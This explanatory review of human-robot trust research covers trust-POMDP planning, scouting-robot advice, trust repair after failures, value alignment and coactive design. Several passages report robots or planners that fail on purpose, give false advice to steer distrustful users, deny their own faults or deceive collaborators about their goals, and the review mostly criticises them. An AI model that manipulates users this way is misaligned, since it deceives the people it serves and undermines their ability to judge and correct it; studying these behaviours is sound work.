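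The evidence that trust improves the prediction is thin. The researchers compared this model with one in which the person's estimate for each object never changes. The log-likelihood, a measure of fit on which higher is better, was −153.37 with trust and −156.40 without it. But the trust-based model fits two parameters per object instead of one. The Akaike criterion, a common correction for extra parameters, subtracts one point of log-likelihood per parameter, which would cancel almost all of the 3.03-point advantage.

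### Planning with hidden trust

The trust-POMDP combines these two parts with a planner. Its state consists of the objects left on the table and the person's trust. The robot can see the objects but not the person's trust, so it keeps a probability for each of the seven trust levels and updates them after seeing what the person does.

Some actions reveal more about trust than others. Suppose a person is equally likely to be a doubter, who gives the robot a 50% chance of success with every object, or a believer, who gives it 90%. If she lets the robot take the glass, the probability that she is a believer rises to 95%. If she lets it take the can, the probability is 75%. For the bottle it is only 53%, since a doubter would usually let the robot take the bottle too.

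The planner weighs the points an action earns now against its effect on later trust. Suppose the robot never fails, and a person who now thinks it has a 50% chance of clearing the glass would raise that to 90% after watching it clear the other four objects. Reaching for the glass first is worth only 0.14 points on average, because she will nearly always step in. Leaving it until last is worth about 2.5 points, even after the planner's discount of 1% per step, so the robot should begin with the bottles.

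Researchers have since adapted the approach to other tasks. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023), for example, applies it to route planning under a human supervisor.

### Tests with people

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues compared the trust-POMDP with a "myopic" planner that ignored changes in trust. The myopic robot took the glass first, then the can, then the bottles. The trust-POMDP robot started with the bottles and left the glass until last. Both robots always succeeded, and neither used the participants' questionnaire answers.

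The online experiment had 201 participants, and another 20 people worked with a real robot. Teams with the trust-POMDP robot scored significantly more points in both experiments. Online, they stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass than people working with the myopic robot. With the real robot, they stepped in 100% and 71% less often, although each condition had only ten people.

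Because the robot never failed, every intervention lost the team points, and more trust could only help. The tests therefore show that the planner can reduce the harm from undertrust, but they provide no evidence about overtrust. They also don't show that the robot needed to estimate trust. A fixed rule of starting with the least risky objects would have produced the same order, and neither test included a robot that followed such a rule.

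Trust grew during the task with both robots, which may help explain why average trust did not differ significantly between the two conditions. The trust-POMDP robot reached for the glass after trust had grown, while the myopic robot reached for it before then.

### Do first impressions count more?

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues explained the similar averages partly by a primacy effect, in which early events influence a judgment more than later ones. In their data, trust rose more when the robot succeeded with an object early than when it did so late. People intervened more at the start with the myopic robot, but those who let it take the glass gained a lot of trust, which could have balanced the average.

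This pattern could arise without a primacy effect, because trust on a seven-point scale has less room to rise once it is high, and the linear-Gaussian rule makes gains smaller at high trust.

Studies that varied the timing of failures have had different results. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) had 40 people ride in a simulated self-driving car that swerved into the next lane either early or late in the drive, and asked them about their trust eight times per drive. Trust fell immediately after the failures and then fully recovered, whether the failures came early or late.

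Ebinger and colleagues also criticized an earlier study that had found early failures more damaging. That study added up the trust ratings from the whole session. An early failure was followed by many low ratings while trust recovered, whereas the session ended soon after a late failure, so the totals could differ even if both failures did the same damage.

Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, ran two experiments in which a total of 713 people corrected an image classifier's attempts to locate faces. In the first, the classifier's overall accuracy was 60%, but it rose from 40% to 80% for some people and fell from 80% to 40% for others. The order had a small effect on how much people agreed with the classifier, but no effect when the change came between two separate sessions.

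The disagreement may arise because distrust cuts people off from new evidence in some tasks but not in others. Pesenti and colleagues' participants saw every output of the classifier, whether they trusted it or not. A person who keeps stopping the table-clearing robot never sees what it can do, and the simulated drone operators who abandoned the automated arrow after early failures were in a similar position. No experiment has tested this explanation directly.

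### Failing on purpose

If a robot is likely to break the glass, the person should step in, so high trust becomes a problem. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues studied this case in simulation, with a robot that fails with the glass nine times in ten. Letting the robot try lowers the score by 7.8 points on average, whereas stepping in doesn't lower it.

At first the simulated robot could influence trust only through the order of the objects. The best policy was to start with the glass, when trust was lowest and the person was most likely to step in. The researchers then allowed the robot to fail on purpose with any object and cut the reward for a bottle from 1 point to 0.3. The best policy now had these steps:

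1. The robot reaches for the can to find out how much the person trusts it.
2. If she steps in, her trust is already low, and the robot has no need to reduce it further.
3. If she lets the robot proceed, her trust is probably high, and the robot deliberately fails with the bottles.
4. The robot reaches for the glass last, when she is likely to stop it.

Over 10,000 simulated runs, this policy scored −1.36 points on average, while a policy that maximized trust scored −1.65. Maximizing trust can therefore hurt a team whose robot is unreliable, at least if people behave as the model predicts. Nobody tested the policy on people. The 0.29-point difference is about the value of one bottle.

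The gain also depends on the simulation requiring the robot to reach for every object. If the robot could leave the glass for the person, which is the simplest form of deferral, it would get the same zero points as when she steps in, without first having to lower her trust.

### Deception and honest signals

A robot that fails on purpose deceives its user about what it can do. A fallen bottle does no harm, and the user makes the right decision about the glass, but she makes it because she underestimates how well the robot handles bottles. If she works with the robot again, she may stop it from doing things it does well.

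The policy also undermines the model's assumption that people don't expect the robot to deceive them and that their trust depends mainly on its apparent ability. A user who discovered the deception might stop trusting the robot's purpose as well as its performance, and a single trust score can't distinguish between the two.

*Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) reports the closest test on people. Ten volunteers each worked with a robot to balance a simulated pendulum. In one condition, the robot deliberately unbalanced the pendulum at the start to get the person to do more of the work. The volunteers did more, but the pendulum stayed upright for less of the time.

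The volunteers were also misled. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the robot wanted to keep the pendulum upright fell from 5.60 to 3.45, although that was still one of its goals. They felt they understood the deceptive robot about as well as the honest one. People who misread a robot but feel sure they understand it have little reason to look for their mistake. Losey and Sadigh saw a use for such robots in rehabilitation, where too much assistance can keep patients from exercising. Rewarding a machine for changing a person's behavior can similarly lead it to give manipulative advice.

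Honest signals might serve the same purpose as deliberate failures. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues noted that their robot arm could not speak, but an arm can communicate through movement. In *Expressing Robot Incapability* (2018), Kwon, Huang and Dragan programmed a simulated robot to act out what it was trying and failing to do. For example, it kept its gripper on a cup that was too heavy and raised its elbow as if lifting it.

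In the main study of 120 people, 95% of those who saw these movements ranked the correct goal first, compared with 60% of those who saw the robot repeat its failed action. People also rated the expressive robot more trustworthy. But the method doesn't yet cover the wine glass, because it can't express problems with grasping.

A robot can also lower excessive trust by showing more of its evidence. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) built a POMDP that tracks trust and workload and chooses how much information to display. Participants searched simulated buildings for gunmen. Before each search, a robot that was right 70% of the time recommended light or heavy armor. A search took 3 seconds in light armor and 7 in heavy, but meeting a gunman in light armor added 20 seconds.

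Trusting the robot too much wasted time in this task. When the robot recommended light armor, there was still a 30% chance of gunmen, so following the advice took 9 seconds on average, compared with 7 for heavy armor. A person could save time with light armor only by identifying the buildings where the risk was below 20%. The display with the most information helped with this by adding thermal images from inside the building. In most situations, it was also the display most likely to move people from high trust to low.

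The images took time to study, so the planner showed them only when trust was probably very high, and only if its reward put enough weight on correct decisions. In two tests, with 100 and 97 people, the adaptive displays fell between the fullest and the simplest fixed displays in both accuracy and speed. People made the best decisions when they always saw the images. The planner's advantage was letting a designer choose how much accuracy to give up for speed.

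A planner can also account for the robot's need to learn about the person. *Getting to Know One Another* (2020) used a POMDP to help people and robots correct their beliefs about each other's intentions and capabilities, which improved both team performance and trust.

### Repairing trust after real failures

Robots also fail without meaning to, and designers have to decide what the robot should say afterward. Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, tested four kinds of message in a simulated hospital. In each of 60 trials, a participant either sent a robot to deliver medicine by itself or steered it by remote control, and then did a counting task. The robot succeeded in 75% of the deliveries it made alone. After a failure, it gave one of these messages:

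- a short explanation, such as having mixed up the room numbers
- a long explanation, which added detail about the cause and the remedy
- an apology with a promise that it would not happen again
- a denial, such as blaming the room information it had received.

The researchers fitted an input-output hidden Markov model to the choices of 16 people. Like the trust-POMDP, the model infers hidden trust from behavior, but it has only two trust levels, high and low, and no planner. The inputs are the delivery's outcome and the robot's message, which determine the probability that trust changes. The output is the person's next choice. With high trust, people sent the robot alone on 100% of single-room deliveries and 91% of multi-room deliveries. With low trust, the figures were 51% and 46%.

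The table shows how each event affected trust in the fitted model.

| Event | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Successful delivery | 100% | 21% |
| Failure, short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Failure, long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Failure, apology and promise | 67% | 4% |
| Failure, denial | 88% | 0% |

Denial was the best message for keeping trust, and the long explanation was best for rebuilding it. The model's estimates of trust rose with the participants' own ratings, which supports interpreting the hidden state as trust. But there would have been at most about 240 failures, or 60 for each message, even if people had sent the robot alone every time, so the difference between 10% and 4% could come from a few events. The robot never stayed silent after a failure, so the study can't show whether any message was better than none.

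Mangalindan and colleagues advised against using denial to hide a robot's fault, and denial may not work reliably. According to research summarized in *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), apologies in which a robot accepts blame can work better than denial, and denial can be less effective than saying nothing.

Promises are risky if the robot may fail again. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, cite an experiment by Nesset and colleagues in which trust fell further when the robot broke a promise than when it had not responded to its first failure. The medicine study couldn't test this properly, because each trial introduced a robot with a new name. Trust is hard to repair after repeated failures, with or without a promise. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes experiments by Esterwood and Robert in which no strategy brought trust back to its original level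 after several failures. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), 90% of participants were willing to try again after one failure, but only 63% after two.

Tabatabaei and colleagues had 54 people solve puzzles with a real robot that failed in three of the six rounds. When the robot failed to grasp a piece or put it in the wrong place, trust stayed higher if it acknowledged the problem. A vague apology that something might have gone wrong kept trust about as high as a correct explanation followed by a repair. When the robot froze for 15 seconds, an acknowledgment made no significant difference to trust.

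A robot may repair trust most effectively by succeeding at its task. In the medicine study, a successful delivery was twice as likely to restore trust as the best message. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 326 people bet either on a robot putting a bottle in the trash or on a coin toss. Confidence in the robot fell sharply after it failed to pick up the bottle or froze, but recovered without any apology or explanation after people watched it succeed.

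Success also gives people a reason to trust the robot, whereas a persuasive message can restore trust that the robot doesn't deserve. In the medicine study, a successful robot delivery earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and a manual one earned 30. At a 75% success rate, sending the robot alone earned an average of 12.5 points, less than half the score for manual delivery. To match manual delivery, the robot would have needed a success rate of about 87%. Judged by delivery points alone, participants who lost trust in the robot and took over were right, and a message that kept their trust high would have lowered their scores.

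## A scouting robot that advises a searcher: rewards, manipulation and shared values

A scouting robot only gives advice and leaves every decision to the person, whereas the table-clearing robot did the work itself and the person could only stop it. Yaohui Guo, Shreyas Bhat, Jessie Yang and their colleagues have studied a scouting robot in simulations and experiments. In their task, a person searches a town's buildings one after another for threats such as gunmen. The robot scans each building first and recommends going in with or without protection. Using protection takes time, but going in without it can lead to injury.

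Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, put numbers on this choice for a simulated mission of 15 buildings. With their weights for lost health and lost time, each search has one of these costs:

| Searcher's choice | Threat in the building | No threat |
|---|---|---|
| Wears protective gear | 61 | 50 |
| Goes in without gear | 110 | 6 |

Wearing the gear is better when the probability of a threat is above about 47%. The searcher has only intelligence reports from before the mission. The researchers assumed that the robot's scan is more accurate than these reports, so its advice is usually worth taking.

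### Trust as a record of successes and failures

To plan its advice, the robot must predict whether the searcher will follow it. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, modeled trust as a number between 0 and 1 that follows a Beta distribution. The distribution's shape depends on two positive numbers, α for the person's good experiences with the robot and β for the bad ones. Predicted trust is the distribution's average, α / (α + β). Each success adds a fixed amount to α, and each failure adds a fixed amount to β.

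In the scouting simulation, a success adds 10 and a failure adds 20. A searcher who starts with α = 100 and β = 50 has a trust of 0.67. Her trust then changes as follows:

1. The robot succeeds, and trust rises to 110 / 160, or 0.69.
2. The robot fails, and trust falls to 110 / 180, or 0.61.
3. The robot succeeds again, and trust rises to 120 / 190, or 0.63.

Trust becomes more stable as experience accumulates. A failure at the start would have lowered it by 0.08, but at α = 1,000 and β = 500 the same failure lowers it by only 0.01.

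If the robot's reliability stays at *r*, trust settles at

*r* × success weight / (*r* × success weight + (1 − *r*) × failure weight)

With weights of 10 for successes and 20 for failures, trust in a robot that is right 80% of the time settles at 0.67, and trust in one that is right 90% of the time settles at 0.82. Trust matches reliability in the long run only if successes and failures count equally. If we read trust as an estimate of reliability, a person who weighs failures more heavily will therefore undertrust the robot however long they work together.

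Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who had worked with four simulated drones for 100 trials and rated their trust after each trial. The model used each person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that to predict the rest. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two earlier models. Guo and Yang had restricted the earlier models to the drones' performance history, although one of those models normally also uses the person's behavior.

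The model fitted some people badly. Guo and Yang called those whose trust swung up and down "oscillators", and those who almost never trusted the drones "disbelievers". The model also assumes that the robot's ability stays constant and that the person learns immediately whether the robot succeeded.

### When false advice pays

Guo and colleagues compared two assumptions about what a searcher does when she rejects the robot's advice. In the disuse model, she falls back on her own judgment. In the reverse psychology model, she does the opposite of what the robot recommended. In both models, the probability that she follows the advice equals her trust.

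Suppose the robot is certain a building contains a threat and the searcher's trust is 0.2. If it recommends gear, a reverse-psychology searcher will wear it 20% of the time, and the expected loss is about 100. If it recommends going in without gear, she will wear it 80% of the time, and the expected loss falls to about 71. A planner whose reward counts only the mission's losses will therefore choose the false advice.

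When the searcher finds the gunman, the false advice counts as a failure and her trust falls further, which makes false advice more effective at the next building. In the simulation, very low trust was about as valuable to the planner as very high trust because both made the searcher predictable. Near a trust of 0.5, the planner tended to choose false advice because failures change trust faster than successes do. Guo and colleagues described this as manipulation. The table-clearing robot that failed on purpose also lowered trust, but it did so to make the person step in, whereas the scouting robot uses the searcher's distrust to steer her.

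Whether the planner manipulates the searcher depends on the model of the person it assumes. With the disuse model and the same reward, the planner gave honest advice, because a searcher who ignored the advice would rely on poorer information.

### A bonus for gaining trust

To correct the manipulation, Guo and colleagues added a bonus to the reward whenever the advice raises trust, which in their simulation means whenever it proves right:

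reward at building *k* = mission reward + λ(*k*) × (1 if trust rises, 0 if not)

They set λ(*k*) to 80 / (1 + e^(0.5*k*)), so the bonus is about 30 points at the first building, 1.4 at the eighth and 0.04 at the last. In the example above, false advice saves 29 points, so the bonus just outweighs it at the first building but not at the later ones. A shrinking bonus can still keep the advice honest over a whole mission, because if early honest advice lifts trust above 0.5, honest advice becomes the best choice for the mission even without the bonus.

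The table shows average results over 10,000 simulated missions for a robot that assumed reverse psychology and had an accurate scan. Scores are negative because they are sums of penalties, so a score closer to zero is better.

| Initial trust | Reward | Score if searchers do the opposite | Score if they use their own judgment | Final trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | Mission only | −798 | −716 | 0.60 |
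| 0.67 | Mission plus bonus | −801 | −698 | 0.63 |
| 0.33 | Mission only | −768 | −809 | 0.22 |
| 0.33 | Mission plus bonus | −833 | −763 | 0.35 |

For searchers who start with fairly high trust, the bonus lowers the score by almost nothing. For distrustful searchers who really do the opposite of what the robot advises, it lowers the score by 65 points, and their trust ends up barely higher than it began. The planner still gives false advice at the last building if trust is low, because there are no later buildings where it could benefit from more trust.

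The bonus also offers some protection if the robot's assumption is wrong. With distrustful searchers who use their own judgment, it improved the score from −809 to −763, while a robot that correctly assumed disuse scored −711.

Giving the robot a bonus for being trusted encourages honesty only when the searcher can tell good advice from bad. In this task, she can tell as soon as she enters the building. If she couldn't, the same bonus might reward advice that was merely persuasive.

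It is doubtful that people do the opposite of what a robot advises when they distrust it. Guo and colleagues cited research on reverse psychology between people but ran no experiment. In *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022) had 45 people search 100 buildings with a robot that assumed they would behave this way and whose reward included a shrinking bonus for trust. They didn't test the assumption and recommended trying other models of behavior.

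### Learning what the searcher values

So far, the robot and the searcher have given injury and delay the same relative weights, but real people weigh them differently. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates a person's rewards from her choices, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and finds a policy.

In the scouting task, the searcher puts a weight *w* on health and 1 − *w* on time, and the robot has to estimate *w*. It assigns a probability to each possible weight and updates these probabilities after every choice she makes. It assumes that she follows its advice with a probability equal to her trust and otherwise usually picks the option that is better by her own weights.

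Suppose a searcher is equally likely to be cautious (*w* = 0.8) or hurried (*w* = 0.4). An injury and a delay each carry a penalty of 10 before weighting, the chance of a threat is 50%, her trust is 0.5, and the robot recommends going in without protection. If she uses protection anyway, the probability that she is cautious rises to 98%. If she follows the advice, the probability falls only to 36%, because she may have followed it out of trust, so her choice reveals less about her values than if she had rejected the advice.

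Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, compared three strategies in an experiment with 12 engineering students:

- The non-learner assumed that the student shared its weights.
- The non-adaptive learner estimated the student's weights and used them to predict her trust and behavior, but kept its own weights when choosing advice.
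- The adaptive learner estimated her weights and adopted them.

Each student completed three missions of 40 buildings, one with each strategy. The advice counted as a success if following it gave a result at least as good as not following it, judged by the student's estimated weights. In the model, a distrustful student would use her own judgment, so the reward needed no bonus for trust. On a questionnaire after each mission, students reported the most trust in the adaptive learner, and they also agreed with its advice most often. Their average trust during the mission was significantly higher with the adaptive learner than with the non-learner, but not significantly higher than with the non-adaptive learner.

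Bhat, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, reported two larger experiments with the same three strategies. In the first, with 30 students, the robot started from weights estimated from earlier participants. In the second, with 24 students, it started by treating all weights as equally likely. The performance score combined the health and time remaining, weighted by the preference each student stated before the mission.

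| Measure | Non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust, informed start | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Agreements out of 40, informed start | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Performance, informed start | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| Average trust, uninformed start | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Agreements out of 40, uninformed start | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Performance, uninformed start | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

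Adapting to each student raised trust and agreement only when the robot started without a good guess of the student's priorities. Most students cared more about health than time, so weights estimated from earlier students already suited them. When the robots started with those weights, students were slightly less willing to rely on the adaptive learner than on the non-learner, perhaps because the adaptive learner's changing advice was harder to predict.

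None of the differences in performance was statistically significant. The students saw the estimated threat level and the search times, so they could decide well without the advice. The adaptive learner may have earned trust largely by recommending what the students would have done anyway, which also made the work feel easier. Such advice adds little to a team's results. The 12-person study used the same design as the second experiment, and its data collection was still under way, so the two samples may overlap.

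These figures also count against the reverse psychology model. The simple form of the model predicts that people agree with the advice at a rate equal to their trust. Students who rated their trust in the non-learner at 0.42 should have agreed about 17 times in 40, but they agreed 28 times. The disuse model can explain this if the students' own judgment matched the advice about half the time. The comparison is rough because a rating on a slider is not necessarily a probability of following advice.

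### Should the robot adopt the person's values?

In *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024) simulated missions with many combinations of weights and found that the effect of mismatched values on trust depended on how common threats were. Trust stayed high when threats were rare, even if the robot and the searcher had different values, but a cautious searcher lost trust in a robot that took risks when threats were common.

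Shared values could also fail to produce trust. When both the robot and the searcher were extremely cautious, her trust was generally low. The robot recommended protection based on the danger it expected, but the searcher judged the advice by what she found, so protection looked like a waste of time whenever the building was empty. Any adviser on rare dangers would face the same problem if the client judged each piece of advice by its outcome.

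Bhat and colleagues questioned whether a robot should match the person's values completely, since one person's preferences may not be best for the team. A soldier in a hurry might accept risks that her commander would not. Inverse reinforcement learning can estimate from her choices how she weighs speed against risk, but it doesn't determine whose preferences the robot should follow.

### Training by direct feedback

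A person can also teach a machine by judging its behavior, without making the choices herself. In 2009, Knox and Stone introduced a method for this called TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). According to *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), the software treats each judgment as −1, 0 or 1 and works out which recent actions the judgment refers to. It then fits a model that predicts the person's feedback on any action in any situation, and takes the action with the highest predicted feedback.

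The trainer doesn't need to be good at the task. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes a later version, Deep TAMER, that outperformed its human trainers. *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration* (2019) cites an argument by MacGlashan and colleagues that human feedback, unlike an ordinary reward, depends on how the machine currently behaves. For example, a trainer may praise a beginner for a move that she would criticize in an expert.

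Maximizing feedback can also conflict with doing the task well. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an experiment in which researchers made a machine behave worse whenever its trainer's feedback slowed down. The trainers gave more feedback, but the machine performed worse.

In the scouting task, feedback of −1, 0 or 1 would not show how much worse an injury is than a delay. Suppose a searcher marks each piece of advice as right or wrong according to what she finds in the building. A machine trained on these marks would recommend protection only when a threat was more likely than not, even if she would gladly lose time to avoid a one-in-ten chance of injury. Inverse reinforcement learning could infer this preference from her choices if its model of how she chooses is roughly right.

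### Changing the explanation instead of the advice

Akash and colleagues' planner can influence a searcher's trust without giving false advice, by choosing how much evidence to show with each armor recommendation. Its POMDP has four hidden states, which combine high or low trust with high or low workload. The planner infers trust from whether the searcher accepts the advice, and workload from how long she takes to respond.

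The researchers fitted the model to 196 people, each of whom searched 45 buildings. In the fitted model, 87% of people start with high trust. A person with high trust accepts the advice 98% of the time, and one with low trust rejects it more than 99% of the time. Average response times are about 0.7 seconds at low workload and 3 seconds at high workload.

With these figures, a single rejection by a new participant turns an 87% probability of high trust into an 87% probability of low trust, if we ignore any effect of the advice itself. The model's "trust" is therefore almost the same thing as compliance. Its "workload" has a similar weakness, since a person who is not under strain may still respond slowly because she has more to read.

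Too much trust wastes time when the robot recommends light armor. But when it recommends heavy armor, following the advice takes 7 seconds and ignoring it takes 17 on average, so the planner acts to raise trust.

With equal weights on decisions and response times, the planner never showed the robot's thermal images and mostly used a simpler display with a bar for the level of danger. It began to show the images when the weight on decisions rose to 0.91, and showed them more often at 0.95. The researchers had fitted the model to people who saw the same display throughout a mission, so it doesn't account for any confusion caused by switching displays.

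### Enough trust for the task

Guo's bonus rewards gains in trust, and much other research aims to repair trust after a failure. In July, Webb and Hunt (2026) proposed in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* that teams instead aim for "trust satisficing", keeping trust good enough for the task at hand. The level of trust needed changes during a mission, even if the robot makes no mistakes.

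The costs in Guo's simulation illustrate this. Suppose the robot recommends gear and is equally accurate whether or not there is a threat. A searcher who had put the chance of a threat at 30% should follow the advice if she believes the robot is right at least 68% of the time. If she had put the chance at 10%, she should follow it only if she believes the robot is right at least 89% of the time. The same level of trust can therefore be enough at one building and too low at the next.

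In Webb and Hunt's scheme, software estimates trust during the mission from signs such as how often people override the robot, how close they stay to it and where they look. It then compares this estimate with the trust that the next task requires. If trust is too low, the robot can explain its actions or take other steps to build trust. If trust is too high for what the robot can do, it can warn people of its limits. The team can also give a person more control so that the task requires less trust. For example, an unreliable drone near civilians would hand over control, while a slow rover mapping an empty building could work alone.

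Webb and Hunt doubted that robots could resolve moral conflicts by learning values in advance. They wanted people to keep responsibility for such decisions and to agree before the mission on when to transfer control. The adaptive learner, by contrast, adopts a person's values and continues to advise.

Their main evidence is an earlier experiment in which 22 people each worked with two mobile robots in a space of about 200 square meters. The researchers tracked everyone's movements and interrupted communication with the robots during the task. One participant said of the interruption, "Once you've broken the trust, there is no trust." Changes in people's trust correlated with how closely their movements matched those of the robot they used most.

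The result suggests that a robot might detect falling trust without asking questions, but a correlation in 22 people can't show whether trust changed the movements or the movements changed trust. Webb and Hunt also gave no method for calculating how much trust a task requires. Testing the proposal itself would require comparing teams that manage trust this way with teams that only repair it after failures, and they reported no such comparison.

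## Disaster-response and evacuation robots: dividing roles by interdependence

In the scouting task, the robot always advised the searcher, who always made the decision. Disaster robots need a more flexible division of work, because smoke, rubble or a poor radio link can leave the robot or its operator unable to do a step that was easy an hour earlier. Research on dividing such work often uses the term "interdependence", which has three meanings. In social psychology, it means how much each person's results depend on what the other does. The engineers Matthew Johnson and Jeffrey Bradshaw use it to mean the ways team members support each other during a task. William Lawless, who studies human-machine teams, uses it to mean that team members can't be understood one at a time.

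### Outcome matrices

The social psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut represented a situation as an outcome matrix, a table of what each party gains or loses under each combination of their actions. Suppose an office worker meets a guide robot during a fire. In each cell of this invented matrix, the first number is her outcome and the second is the robot's score, which its designers set.

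| | Robot leads to a nearby exit | Robot leads the wrong way |
|---|---|---|
| She follows the robot | 10, 10 | −10, −10 |
| She leaves by the door she came in | 4, 0 | 4, 0 |

The robot's choice makes a difference of 20 points to her if she follows, and none if she leaves by the familiar door. The robot's score also depends on her, since choosing the right exit earns it 10 points if she follows and nothing if she doesn't.

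Game theory uses the same kind of table, but it assumes that both parties maximize their own outcomes and know all the payoffs, and that the payoffs stay fixed. Interdependence theory drops these assumptions, so it describes people in a fire better but predicts their actions less well. Razin and Feigh (2021), in *Committing to interdependence*, observed that game theorists and human-robot interaction researchers had spent three decades developing separate theories of trust.

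### Recognizing a situation that calls for trust

Wagner and Arkin (2008), in *Analyzing social situations for human–robot interaction*, gave a robot a way to choose its behavior by analyzing such matrices. In *Recognizing Situations that Demand Trust*, Wagner and Arkin (2011) then turned Lee and See's definition of trust into a test that a robot could run. A situation demands trust if it meets four conditions:

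1. The trusted party doesn't act before the trusting party.
2. If the trusting party takes the risky action, her outcome depends on the other's choice by more than a set threshold.
3. If she takes the safe action, her outcome depends on the other's choice by less than a second threshold.
4. Trust that works out is better for her than the safe action, which is better than trust that fails.

The fire scenario passes the test if the robot picks its route after the worker decides to follow. Wagner and Arkin set both thresholds at 6 in their trials. With those thresholds, the risky action's outcomes, 10 and −10, are far enough apart (a difference of 20), and the safe action's outcomes, both 4, are close enough together (a difference of 0). The safe outcome also falls between the two risky ones, as the test requires.

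Wagner and Arkin applied the test to five standard situations, and two of them required trust. The prisoner's dilemma did not. Each player in this game does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. A player scored 8 or 0 points for cooperating and 12 or 4 for betraying, depending on the partner's choice. The payoff from betrayal therefore depended too much on the partner for betrayal to count as a safe action. Wagner and Arkin called this a borderline case and wrote that raising the 8 to 9 and adjusting the thresholds would change the answer. It would not under their own fourth condition, because 9 is still less than the 12 a player can get by betraying.

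The thresholds were arbitrary and the trials involved no people, so the results show only that the test matches its designers' intuitions. The test also doesn't determine whether the worker should trust the robot. To decide that, she needs to estimate the chance *p* that it will lead her to the exit. Following the robot is better on average when 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) is more than 4, which means *p* is above 70%. If smoke near the familiar door lowers the value of that route from 4 to −6, she should follow the robot whenever *p* is above 20%. A person who follows an unreliable robot may therefore be making a sensible choice between two bad options.

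### Following a robot that had already failed

Paul Robinette and colleagues simulated a fire emergency in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016). A robot guided each participant to a meeting room. For half of them, it went into the wrong room and circled there before finding the right one. Later, an alarm went off and artificial smoke filled the hallway. The robot, now lit up, pointed toward an exit at the back of the building, but participants could also leave by the marked door they had come in through.

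All 26 participants followed the robot, including the half who had just watched it get lost. In small follow-up studies in which the robot failed in other ways, it pointed some participants toward a dark room with no visible exit. Most of them still didn't leave the way they had come in.

A result of 13 out of 13 is strong evidence that most people in this situation would follow a robot that had made a mistake. The true share is probably at least 79%. But everyone in the other group followed too, so the experiment couldn't detect whether the mistake lowered trust by too little to change anyone's choice, which it may have done.

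Overtrust is only one explanation. The researchers suggested that people may have seen the robot as an authority in the emergency. Participants may also have suspected that the fire was staged, or assumed that a university would not put them in danger. Someone who believed either would expect a wrong turn to add only a minute of walking, so the situation would not meet Wagner and Arkin's second condition. Haste could also have led people to follow the robot, since a bright pointer is easier to follow than a remembered route. Or people may have thought that the robot could get lost on the way to a meeting room and still know the fire exits.

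In the team's earlier experiments with simulated robots, people were less willing to follow a robot after it made mistakes. Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2019) therefore reported in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* that their experiments partly supported and partly conflicted with their matrix-based account of trust. Researchers could separate the explanations by replacing the robot with a plain illuminated arrow that had earlier pointed the wrong way. If people followed the arrow just as often, the robot's apparent authority would not be needed to explain the result.

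### Coactive design

An outcome matrix takes the available actions as given, but an engineer building a disaster robot has to decide what those actions will be. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) proposes a method for making that decision, starting from how team members can help each other.

Johnson and colleagues called interdependence "hard" when one team member lacks an ability the task requires and another must supply it. It is "soft" when a member could manage alone but would do better with help, such as a warning to watch a step or word that a colleague is running late. From their own observations, they thought that handling soft interdependence well often separated great teams from good ones.

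Help can also create new needs. A guide dog makes up for a blind person's lack of sight, but the person must now be able to tell the dog where to go. Designers therefore have to plan for three properties:

- Observability means that team members can see what matters about each other's status and about what the others know of the task and surroundings.
- Predictability means that members can foresee each other's actions well enough to plan around them.
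- Directability means that members can influence each other, whether by orders, suggestions or warnings.

A robot that Terry Fong built in 2001 illustrates all three. It could avoid obstacles but couldn't always tell whether an obstacle was passable. When it was unsure, it sent a picture to the operator's handheld computer with a yes-or-no question. The picture made the obstacle observable to the operator, asking before going on made the robot predictable, and the operator's answer directed it. If no answer came in time, the robot decided for itself.

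### An analysis table for picking up a hose

The main tool of coactive design is the interdependence analysis table. Designers split a task into steps, then rate how well each team member could perform each step and how much the others could help. The simplified table below follows Johnson and colleagues' account of a remote operator and a humanoid robot picking up a fire hose, with words in place of their color ratings.

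| Step | Robot performs | Operator's help | Operator performs | Robot's help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize the hose | Cannot | – | Can | Needed (camera images) |
| Keep balance while walking to it | Can | None | Cannot | – |
| Position the hand | Can, with some failures | Makes success likelier | Can, with some failures | Makes success likelier |
| Check the grasp | Cannot | – | Can | Needed (3D view) |

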